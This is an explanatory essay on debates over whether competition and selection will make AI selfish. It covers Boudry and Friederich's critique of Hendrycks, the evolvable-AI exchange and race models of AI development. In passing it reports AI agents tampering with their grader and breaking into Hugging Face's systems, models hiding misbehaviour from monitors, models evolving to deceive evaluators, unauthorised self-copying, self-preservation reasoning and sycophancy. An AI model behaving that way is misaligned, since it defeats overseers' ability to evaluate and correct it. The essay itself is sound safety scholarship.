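# Maarten Boudry's critique of evolutionary AI risk and the wider arguments from competition

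## The evolutionary argument and Boudry's objection

Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe begin with competition. Companies compete for customers and governments compete for military advantage, and some writers expect this rivalry to produce AI systems that nobody would have chosen. The evolutionary version of the argument holds that AI systems compete with one another much as organisms do, so natural selection will act on them and make them as selfish as it has made most living things. An early version appeared in 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, when the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to rule the world and its inhabitants. A much more rigorous modern version comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco.

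The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied to him in *The Selfish Machine?*, which appeared online in *Philosophical Studies* in September 2024. Boudry is a philosopher of science and was the first holder of the Etienne Vermeersch Chair of Critical Thinking at Ghent University. Friederich teaches philosophy of science at the University of Groningen and has published on AI safety. Boudry has since continued the argument alone in a series of essays.

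### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks was writing against a common reassurance. Humans crave power and fear death because evolution gave their ancestors those drives. AI systems have no such ancestry, so however clever they become, they need not want anything of the kind. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made this case in 2019. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, denied its premise. AI systems, he argued, will have an evolutionary history too, and a very fast one. His argument runs in five steps:

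1. Natural selection does not need DNA. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that are together enough for it: individuals vary, descendants resemble their predecessors (heredity), and some variants leave more descendants than others (differential reproduction).
2. AI development meets all three. AI systems differ in their goals, knowledge and planning ability. Developers make new systems by copying, modifying or imitating old ones. Some systems spread widely and others disappear.
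3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour. Altruism evolves in special circumstances, such as between relatives or where partners return favours. Humans are not kin to AIs and would soon have little to offer them.
4. Competition between companies and between armed forces weakens the safety measures that might hold selection in check, because a developer who holds back loses to one who does not.
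5. The most influential AIs will therefore tend to deceive people, seek power and observe only weak moral constraints, and humans may lose control of them.

The argument depends mostly on steps 3 and 4, which Hendrycks illustrates with two examples of AI in the workplace. In the first, one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent may break the law only rarely, but it has more options, so it will generally do better, and other firms will copy it. In the second example, one system is easy to switch off, while another is so entangled in daily operations that switching it off would be inconvenient. The entangled system is more likely to stay in use.

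Hendrycks defines selfishness by its effects, as behaviour that helps a system spread its own information, often at the expense of others. By that standard, an AI that takes over a task and leaves people jobless has often behaved selfishly, even if it intends nothing and has no concept of a human. Boudry and Friederich use the word more narrowly, calling an AI agent selfish to the extent that its own continued existence, and perhaps its reproduction, is among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. Some of the disagreement comes from this difference, since an AI could easily be selfish in Hendrycks's sense and not in theirs. In what follows, "selfish AI" has the narrower sense.

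To show that selection is not a peculiarity of biology, Hendrycks also appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next. A standard form is

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the trait, w is the number of descendants an individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz̄ is the change in the average trait. In the last term, Δz is the difference between descendants and their parent, so that term is zero when descendants match their parents exactly. Only the covariance then remains, and the trait becomes more common if individuals with more of it leave more descendants. Hendrycks is right that the equation isn't specific to genes, but it isn't specific to selfishness either, since z can be any trait. Whether the covariance is positive for selfishness depends on who or what decides which individuals reproduce, and Boudry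 and Friederich base their objection on this.

### More and less Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich accept the first two steps. AI development does satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but so do many processes that have little in common. To sort these processes, they borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Each dimension measures one way a population can resemble the textbook case, such as how faithfully individuals copy themselves or how smoothly reproductive success changes with small changes in the organism. Animals that inherit small random mutations from their parents are close to the textbook case. Empires are marginal because they grow and conquer one another but do not clearly have offspring. Most computer viruses are marginal because they copy themselves without mutating.

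Boudry and Friederich find that AI is some way from the textbook case of Darwinian evolution on several dimensions. Variation in animals comes largely from copying errors and the reshuffling of genes. In AI it might come from copying errors or from deliberate changes by engineers, and Hendrycks does not settle which. An animal inherits its genes from its parents, but an AI company can borrow an idea from a competitor's product, particularly if the competitor publishes its work openly. Biologists call this horizontal transmission, and it means that the branches of the family tree can mix after they split. Engineers can also throw out a design and start again, a leap that evolution by small modifications almost never makes.

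These differences are real, but it's not obvious how reassuring they are. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that bacteria routinely swap genes horizontally, and bacteria have still evolved resistance to antibiotics. A large change in design can produce a dangerous result as easily as a safe one.

Their case rests on the dimension of directedness. Engineers partly understand how their systems work and can predict, imperfectly, what a change will do. They use this foresight to choose which variants to make and then which to keep. Boudry and Friederich consider the second choice more consequential. Even if every variant arose at random, an intelligent selector could still decide what the population became.

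### Dogs, cats and control of reproduction

Lewontin's conditions can be met whether a famine or a kennel owner determines which animals reproduce. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses this minimal definition to establish that natural selection will act on AI, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, in which no foresighted agent decides which variants reproduce. His examples of selfishness in nature fit this objection because they all come from blind selection. Lions kill the cubs of rival males, cuckoos leave their eggs in other birds' nests, and the lancet liver fluke drives an infected ant up a blade of grass to be eaten.

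Boudry and Friederich object to arguments that start with one definition of natural selection and finish with another, because predictions about the character of AI systems depend on which definition is used. They do not much mind whether people call breeding a form of natural selection, since that is a dispute about words.

Dogs are their main example. Dogs vary in temperament, puppies tend to inherit it, and some dogs have more puppies than others, so all of Lewontin's conditions hold. Yet breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, because they usually don't let dogs that attack people reproduce. A toy calculation with the Price equation shows that natural selection in Lewontin's sense can produce opposite outcomes, depending on who or what does the selecting. In an imaginary kennel, half the dogs bite (z = 1), half do not (z = 0), and puppies behave exactly like their parents.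 The owner lets every gentle dog have two puppies and every biter none. Average reproduction is 1, the covariance between biting and reproduction is −0.5, and the share of biters falls to zero in one generation. If the same dogs instead lived where only the biters got enough food to raise two puppies each, the covariance would be +0.5 and every dog in the next generation would bite.

Some breeders want aggression and have produced fighting dogs such as pit bulls. Boudry and Friederich treat these breeds as support for their view, because the outcome follows the breeder's wishes. The breeds also show why a domesticated system need not be safe, because domestication in this sense requires only that people control the selection, not that they choose wisely or kindly. An army could develop AI weapons and keep improving whichever ones killed most effectively. Its engineers would control every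 step of the weapons' reproduction, so the weapons would count as domesticated, and they would be extremely dangerous.

The test comes from biology, where an animal usually counts as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats meet this test only partly, since most roam and choose their own mates. Animals that escape human control altogether become feral. Boudry and Friederich argue that, by this test, AI systems have so far been thoroughly domesticated. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5. It did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other language models in the wild and spreading slightly altered copies of itself. Developers do sometimes use evolutionary methods inside a contained environment, but they decide when to start and stop the process and what to do with the results.

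The analogy with animals is imperfect in a way that may favour Boudry's side. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), an essay for general readers, Boudry observes that thousands of years of breeding have left the survival instinct of farm animals intact. Cattle and pigs still put up a fight at slaughter, and dogs still resist going to the vet. Breeders were working against drives that natural selection had already produced. AI systems are not descended from wild animals, so their makers may have less to undo. But as Boudry notes in a later essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), language models learn from text by human beings, "with all our foibles and inner demons", and can reproduce what that text contains.

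### Hendrycks's reason for ignoring the distinction

The editor of the special issue that published the paper announced it in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, writing that it shows serious problems in the evolutionary case. That seems right about the step from Lewontin's conditions to selfishness, because the conditions alone do not imply selfishness. But Hendrycks had anticipated the distinction between natural and artificial selection, and he explains in an appendix why he set it aside.

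Boudry and Friederich report one of Hendrycks's reasons, that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Hendrycks cites Godfrey-Smith for this, the philosopher whose framework they use against him. His main reason is that the people nominally in charge of AI development have far less freedom than the word "selection" suggests. A company that must keep up with its rivals picks whatever keeps it competitive, which may not be what its staff would pick if they could choose freely. If competition determines the choice, he sees no point in calling the result artificial. On this view, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection."

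He also worries that selecting against selfishness may fail in practice. If some developers breed selfishness out of their systems, others may build selfish ones that perform better. Once a system is embedded in infrastructure, it may be too late to select against any of its traits. An AI that understands its situation may also hide the traits its developers are trying to remove.

So the charge of equivocation is a little too quick, because Hendrycks makes a substantive claim that selectors under enough pressure hardly count as selectors. But that claim is not enough to get from commercial pressure to selfish AI. A breeder who is desperate for money still has foresight, and what she breeds depends on what buyers will pay for. Hendrycks also needs the premise that selfish systems win more business, or more wars, than obedient ones. His best illustration of this is the agent told not to get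 caught. That agent is dangerous, but it breaks the law on behalf of the company that owns it, and it is not selfish in the narrower sense because nothing in the story gives it a wish to survive or to defy its owner.

In the second half of their paper, Boudry and Friederich discuss market pressure and worries about deceptive and opaque systems, and they point to aviation and nuclear power as competitive industries that became safer. Hendrycks does not appear to have answered them in print. His lecture slides from April 2024, five months before their paper, restate his case as two premises and a conclusion but do not address the distinction.

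### What the paper leaves open

Boudry and Friederich conclude only that nobody has yet made a compelling case that market competition will produce selfish AI through natural selection. They do not claim that advanced AI is safe, or even that it will never be selfish.

They put one rival argument, the thesis of instrumental convergence, outside the paper's scope. *Instrumental Convergence?* by Gallow defines it as the thesis that a wide range of ends have common means, among them self-preservation and the acquisition of resources. The AI researcher Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. If the thesis is sound, a capable AI might resist its makers without having evolved, and the comparison between selective breeding and natural selection would be irrelevant.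 Hendrycks also contrasts instrumental convergence with what he calls "fitness convergence" in his appendix, and he notes that hoarding power can make an agent less fit when it has competitors.

Boudry has since taken a position on the question that the joint paper avoided. He calls the argument from instrumental convergence "weak and speculative" in his essay on the brooms, and in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) he writes that it rests on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation. He explains his reasoning most clearly in *What Does AI Want?*, where he distinguishes two things called "goals". Evolved creatures have drives that are tied to a sense of self and persist across situations, while the goals people give to software are narrow and depend on context. These are Boudry's own views, which the 2024 paper doesn't defend and its argument doesn't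 depend on.

The joint paper also leaves room for catastrophes that are not Darwinian. A scheming AI might fool its makers without selfishness having built up over many generations. Boudry and Friederich say that their argument does not rule this out, and they admit that it would be small consolation to the victims that natural selection was not to blame. If domestication ended, blind selection would not necessarily return. Advanced AI systems might plan their own evolution, deciding which features to develop and which to drop, with at least as much foresight as human breeders. Boudry and Friederich infer that this process would not favour selfishness as blind selection does. But humans would no longer be choosing, and Boudry and Friederich agree that these scenarios deserve to be taken seriously.

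They fully agree with Hendrycks on one point. Blind selection could take hold if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, and the copies varied. The systems best at gathering computing power and evading removal would survive. They write that superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) that evolved this way would pose "a grave danger to human societies." They cannot rule out that somebody will release such systems by mistake or set up this competition on purpose.

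Boudry, writing alone, is now less worried about AIs going feral and less confident that it can be avoided. He thinks some probably will at some point. He expects a long arms race between them and their pursuers, like the one between malware and antivirus software, but does not think it would be the end of the world. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

Boudry and Friederich had been trying to persuade each other about AI for years, and by Boudry's account their collaboration brought their views closer. Boudry had long believed that a machine could hardly become selfish except by evolving, which is why Hendrycks's paper alarmed him. Friederich was much more worried about AI in general. Boudry says that he now takes evolutionary scenarios more seriously, while Friederich worries less about evolution but remains worried about other routes to disaster. Friederich's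 later work fits this account. In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), he and Dung criticise the habit of treating alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as one well-defined technical problem that a big enough effort could solve. They fear that this picture encourages society to develop AI faster than is responsible.

Competition can cause harm even when AI systems are not selfish. A company that skips safety tests to beat a rival can release a harmful system that has no interest in its own survival, and workers can lose their livelihoods, and later their political weight, to software that does exactly what its owners ask. The distinction between breeding and blind selection bears directly on arguments from competition that depend on AI systems putting their own survival first, but it may not affect those that depend only on what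 competing people and institutions do to one another. The easiest way to sort the arguments is to start with a case close to Hendrycks's, in which thousands of firms, hobbyists and users decide which AIs get copied and no single breeder is in charge.

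## Who does the selecting when many people and markets do

Open-weight models come close to that case. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can copy a model, retrain it and pass on the result, and thousands of users decide which versions spread. In April 2026 three scientists used such models to challenge Boudry and Friederich in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels founded the AI laboratory at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and Eörs Szathmáry is a theoretical biologist who co-wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. They define evolvable AI as AI systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution.

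Boudry condensed his essay on the brooms into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*, which the journal published on 2 July 2026 with a reply from the three. He answered the reply in *What Does AI Want?*. Both sides accept that blind selection of AIs would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how much protection breeding by humans gives in the meantime.

### Breeders and ecosystems

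Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which nobody sets the criteria and whatever copies itself best spreads. Boudry regards these as equivalent to domestication and blind selection.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry give Tierra as their example of an ecosystem. In this program, small pieces of code copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Over many generations without human interference, parasites appeared, and then parasites of the parasites. Tierra ran in a sealed environment, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think some current research is gradually moving towards evolution without human interference. They point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites an agent from an archive and the system then tests the new version. Boudry replies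 that people chose the tests, fixing software bugs and solving coding problems, so people still determine which agents have descendants.

Boudry seems right about who is in charge, but choosing a test does not give people control over what it fails to measure. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, MIT, 2026) models agents that generate variants of themselves, score them and keep the best. If the scoring target is wrong, generating more variants brings the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. In this model, selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but perhaps only slowly.

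### Many breeders or an ecology

The three scientists' first objection is that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. They argue that when users, hobbyists and competitors can all copy and modify a model cheaply, the result, in words Boudry quotes, "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology."

Boudry answers that no central authority bred medieval crops or the older breeds of dog. Thousands of people made their own choices, often unconsciously, and the result was still domestication. He adds that selectors with different tastes should pull AI systems in different directions, as they did with dogs, making it less likely that every system will end up selfish. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) does not address this point.

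This argument is a good answer to the claim that decentralisation by itself turns breeding into blind selection, but it is weaker as reassurance. AI users want many different things, but nearly all of them want a system that is cheap and pleasant to use, and a preference that everyone shares would push every lineage the same way. The example of unconscious breeders also fits poorly with Boudry's earlier argument. He and Friederich had rested their case on the foresight of whoever does the selecting, and people who don't know they are breeding can't have much foresight about the result.

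Many selectors may also have little reason to select carefully. A vicious dog is quite likely to bite the farmer who keeps it, but a badly chosen AI system may harm strangers instead. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a model in which people can reserve their help for AI systems that have benefited them. Working out which systems deserve help takes effort. If everyone shares the benefits equally, people who skip the effort do better, and careful selection dies out. It can survive if careful people gain something extra, but only if enough people are already selecting carefully.

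Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that selection continues after a company has released a docile model. Platforms may favour versions that hold attention or slip past filters, and attackers may favour those that attack well. Boudry grants this, but says people still breed such systems for traits they value. He compares them to cigarettes, which tobacco companies made as addictive as they could. The harm came from the pursuit of profit, and he sees no need to call the product selfish. Similarly, it is simpler to say that people like fluffy dogs than that poodle genes manipulate people's taste for cute animals. He is probably right about the explanation, but he concedes much of the practical worry, since a domesticated system can still be dangerous.

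### A market without customers

Most of this dispute has gone on without experiments. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports one that used agents based on a large language model (LLM). Each population had 20 agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before any question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other.

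In two markets, agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, mistakes were free but each token of output (a word or part of a word) cost one unit. When an agent's balance fell below zero, a new agent replaced it, with a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. A third condition had no money, and the experimenters replaced two agents at random each round to find out what rewording alone would do. They ran each condition ten times. The agents had no memory, never learned the payment rule and got no feedback.

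| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

The collapse in the second market follows from the payment rule. An agent that wrote 309 tokens each time lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. An agent that wrote fewer than 100 tokens could survive indefinitely, even if its answers were bad. Language models do better at arithmetic when they write out the steps, so the agents that saved tokens also made more mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. In eight of the ten runs with a token charge, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder. By then the prompts contained orders such as "You are a silent calculator".

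Under random replacement, answers became longer and more accurate, but the changes were not statistically significant. Rewording therefore can't explain the collapse in accuracy. It may explain some of the increase in token use in the first market, which Pilgrim and colleagues could not attribute to selection.

The experiment had no buyers, and survival depended on a fixed payment rule, so it does not show that buyers can breed harmful AI without meaning to. Nobody looked at the answers and went elsewhere, as most customers would if a calculator were wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor performers are less likely to succeed where people check the work, but they note that in some fields people cannot check it or do not bother to. They used only one model and one kind of task, tuned some of the settings in a pilot, and did not let the agents trade or communicate.

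The experiment is also hard to place in Boudry's distinction between blind selection and domestication. No foresighted agent picked the survivors, which suggests blind selection. But people wrote the payment rule, and Boudry classed the Darwin Gödel Machine as domesticated because people had chosen its tests. Either way, the agents were not selfish in his sense, since they had no goal of staying solvent and did not know that they could go bankrupt. The experiment does show that selecting for one trait can also produce another that nobody asked for, as when dog breeders selected for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe.

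### Breeding for intelligence

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the comparison with livestock breaks down because of what developers select for. Farmers bred animals for thicker fur or better milk, neither of which helps an animal escape. Developers breed AI systems for cognitive ability, which may help them escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, raises the same worry and adds that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control. This rather helps Boudry's case, because if breeders made animals tamer, then people can select for controllability.

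In reply, Boudry points to chess computers, which programmers have been making stronger for decades. They now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control than they were. In his view, greater intelligence doesn't bring a desire for dominance unless somebody programs it in or blind selection produces it.

This is a reasonable answer about motives, but the objection is also about what a system can do, and a chess computer can only choose moves on a board. Newer systems write software and operate other computers. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 test at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 took part in breaking into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents could do this without wanting to dominate anyone, or even to survive. But less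 capable agents could not have broken in, so it is hard to argue that people keep the same control over AI systems as those systems become more capable.

### Judging AI by its behaviour

Müller and colleagues reply that a danger remains even if people keep full control of reproduction. As AI systems become more complex, nobody will fully understand how they work inside, so developers will have to judge them by their behaviour. Tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that the risk is worse because more useful systems tend to be harder to control.

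Boudry concedes that developers will probably have to work this way and that it is "not without risk". But he points out that breeders selected dogs by appearance and behaviour for millennia without knowing anything about genetics.

That history is good evidence that people can change how animals usually behave, but it is much less relevant to rare failures. Suppose an AI model does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A developer who watches it complete 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it ten million tasks, they should expect about ten disasters. Breeders could tolerate an occasional bad dog because it was only one dog, but copies of an AI model share the same parameters, and Lo and Zhao build their model around the possibility that all the copies will fail together.

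### Deception and self-interest

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry hold that AI systems are already competent deceivers, which makes it harder to tell which ones are safe to copy. Boudry denies that this is deception in the biological sense. A moth whose wings imitate something else has no conscious intention, but the genes behind the pattern spread if predators are fooled. Deception always serves some interest, and he argues that a deployed language model has none, because its spread does not depend on whether it fools anybody. People observe "merely the appearance of deception", because language models learned from human writing and continue a story about a schemer as such stories usually go, just as they profess undying love in a romance.

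If Boudry's definition is right, deception cannot be evidence that a system is selfish, because calling its behaviour deception already assumes that it has interests of its own.

Müller and colleagues largely sidestep this. They write that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives AI systems leverage over people, especially when those systems can also act in the world. The systems could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including reproduction with heritable variation, which could start the ecosystem scenario. This argument does not require a selfish deceiver at the outset. Boudry himself allows that the appearance of deception "can be worrying enough", so the practical worry depends less on the word "deception" than the exchange suggests.

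Boudry's claim that nothing is at stake for the model is harder to defend, because it fits poorly with his earlier essay on the brooms. There he argued that a Darwinian account of deception would need deceptiveness to be heritable and deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations. He thought the opposite was happening, because AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively. But companies can act only on the deception they notice. If they reject the models they catch and keep the rest, a model's future depends partly on how well it deceives. Lo and Zhao find that when evaluation is imperfect, harsh penalties can favour systems that merely appear to comply. They cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and the models learned to hide it.

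Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives this possibility a more exact form. Harris, who works at University College London, agrees with Boudry and Friederich that AI evolution will differ radically from the biological kind. AI systems in his model design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each one gets. The population changes according to

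y(t+1) = Q F y(t)

The vector y(t) gives the amount of each program in generation t. F contains each program's fitness, meaning the computing power that people allocate to its descendants. Q contains the probability that a given program will design a given successor. In biology, mutations are small and roughly reversible, but these programs form a branching tree and never return to an earlier design.

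Fitness need not increase in this model, because an AI could keep designing worse successors until its line died out. A program's long-run success depends on how good its whole line of descendants is at producing successful descendants of its own. To prove that fitness approaches the highest reachable value, Harris needs to assume that fitness has a ceiling and that every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which starts a line of descendants just like itself.

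His result on deception also assumes that fooling human evaluators adds to fitness on top of genuine ability. Evolution then selects for both ability and deception. Suppose an honest program scores 8 for ability, while a rival scores 7 for ability and gains 3 more by misleading its evaluators, for a total of 10. If both copy themselves faithfully, the ratio of rivals to honest programs grows by a factor of 10/8 each generation, or about ninefold after ten generations.

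People control reproduction throughout, so Boudry would have to call this population domesticated, yet it evolves to deceive them. That is a serious problem for anyone who expects domestication to produce honest AI, although the programs need not be selfish in Boudry's sense. The model may not fit real AI well, because its AIs do not communicate and cannot change how they design successors in response to one another or to people. Harris also assumes that deception has an additive benefit, but the benefit could be negative if companies caught most deception. He suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. That might remove the reward for fooling people, but the token charge in Pilgrim's market was also objective, and it still produced calculators that did not do arithmetic.

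### How close the ecosystem scenario is

In his letter, Boudry said the three scientists overstated how near the danger is. Müller and colleagues cited in response experiments in which AI models copied themselves, in some cases without authorisation. They acknowledged that this is not yet evolution but thought it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.

They had also asked in April whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with hundreds of millions of years of selection in the wild, whereas AI has had none. They reply that they meant the routes by which such diseases reach humans, which were known before the pandemic and which stricter regulation could have constrained. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route in advance, and expects feral AIs to be just as hard to predict.

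This reflects a disagreement about the burden of proof. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration and argue that, if the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, policymakers should prepare for the worst. Boudry objects that the principle covers the dangers of a new technology but not the harm of doing without it. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. He is more open to a narrower rule against irreversible catastrophe. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how likely such a catastrophe is, which neither side estimates.

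The two sides might argue more productively if they agreed on a threshold for risk. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking five things: whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether changes persist, what produces variation, what selection pressures operate, and what access the system has to the outside world. By these criteria, an open-weight model that people copy by hand would be less concerning than one that could rent its own servers and modify its own instructions.

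### Where other writers place Boudry

The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks wrote about the April paper for general readers in an article republished by Open Forum as *The evolution of AI* (2026). He places Boudry and Friederich in the breeder scenario and describes their proposal as top-down direction of AI evolution. He says tame AI of this kind would serve humanity "or, at least, whoever owns the machine", and warns that it could still escape and go feral. Boudry agrees that it could escape, but "top-down" does not quite fit his view, since he also counts thousands of uncoordinated users as breeders.

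The systems theorist Francis Heylighen sides with Boudry but draws a stronger conclusion than Boudry and Friederich did. Organisms must keep rebuilding themselves or die, and Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that natural selection gave them drives that serve this need. AI systems have no such process to maintain. They take their goals from users, and people keep the technologies that are useful to them. He concludes that scenarios in which selfish AI overpowers humanity can be dismissed. This conclusion depends on users continuing to do the selecting, which Müller and his co-authors doubt.

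Heylighen thinks AI selected for usefulness can still be harmful. When people keep the systems that please them, those systems tend to become sycophantic, and he cites reports of chatbots that encouraged users' paranoid or suicidal thinking.

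## Races between developers and multipolar traps

A company that finds its chatbot is sycophantic can retrain it, but retraining and testing take time, which the company may not want to spend if a rival is close behind. In a race, developers or states gain by putting speed ahead of safety, so the race can end in disaster even if no AI is selfish.

### The race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled how much safety such a race leaves. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing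 teams' precautions don't affect these probabilities.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e = 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

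The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − d. Winning that way is worth about s − d to it, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The trailing team will therefore stay behind only if s − d is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to

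s ≤ d/e

The leader can stay ahead with a safety level of at most d/e, or with complete safety if d/e is 1 or more. With a lead (d) of 0.3 and enmity (e) of 0.6, the limit is 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.8, its rival could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.5. The rival would prefer to do so, because its expected payoff would be just under 0.5, compared with 0.32 from losing. If enmity rises to 1, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

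Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what the teams know. The table applies their formulas to a case where enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2. The most capable team possible therefore has an advantage twice as large as any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
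|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand. Teams that know they are almost level have a strong reason to take fewer precautions, whereas a team that has no idea where it stands must choose its precautions for an average race. Secrecy is not an easy remedy because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, it can stop teams from building the trust they need to reach an agreement.

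Boudry and Friederich do not discuss this model, and nothing in their paper contradicts it. In the model, people choose every design, so the AIs count as domesticated by their test. But the selectors' foresight offers no protection here, because teams cut precautions in response to what they foresee their rivals doing.

The model leaves out a lot. In it, the race happens once and the first AI settles everything, so teams can't lose customers through carelessness or earn a reputation for care. Precautions never help anyone win. A company that expects to sell many products over many years can gain or lose business depending on how careful it is, and Boudry and Friederich's examples come from industries like that.

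### Multipolar traps

A race of this kind can be a multipolar trap, in which each competitor does what is best for itself, all end up worse off, and none can stop alone. In *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander (2014) describes how such traps work. Competition lets one competitor gain an advantage by sacrificing something else of value. The others must make the same sacrifice or lose. Eventually they are all back where they started relative to one another, but without what they gave up. For instance, a clothing manufacturer might want to pay its workers more, but it would have to raise its prices and would lose its customers to cheaper rivals, some of which might also like to pay more.

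The two-team race with enmity of 0.6 fits this description. The leader's expected payoff is 0.5 and its rival's is 0.2. If both took complete precautions, the leader would still win, and both payoffs would double, to 1 and 0.4. But if only the leader took complete precautions, its rival could overtake it by choosing a safety level just under 0.7, and the leader's payoff would fall to about 0.28.

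When enmity is 1, the trailing team gets nothing whether or not there is an agreement, so it has no reason to sign one. Hostility therefore makes the race more dangerous and harder to end. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

Some of Alexander's examples are Darwinian. He imagines rats on a crowded island, where those that spend time on art leave fewer descendants than those that only look for food, until no rat makes art. This is blind selection, and Boudry's objection applies to anyone who assumes that AI companies will breed systems in the same way. It does not apply to the clothing manufacturers, who understand their situation but can't get out of it.

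### Aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich see part of this problem. They grant that market competition can produce outcomes that no company intended, and they ask whether it might breed dangerous and selfish AI. They answer that other risky technologies became safer while companies competed to sell them.

Boudry and Friederich's first example is aviation. Passengers care a great deal about safety, so airlines publish their safety records, and the industry investigates every accident thoroughly. An airline that neglects safety can lose its reputation and then its business. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. They also credit better engineering and national and international regulation for the industry's safety.

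In the early years of nuclear power, some critics expected competition for cheap reactors to weaken safety standards and spread nuclear weapons. Boudry and Friederich reply that nuclear power now has one of the lowest death rates per unit of energy of any source, even counting accidents and waste. They also doubt the prediction about weapons. Some countries did use civilian help for weapons programmes, but others offered nuclear technology to persuade governments not to build bombs.

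These examples show that an industry can compete fiercely and still become safer, so they are evidence that competition need not erode safety. They are much weaker evidence that competition need not produce selfish AI, because no aeroplane or reactor could have become selfish, however badly its makers behaved.

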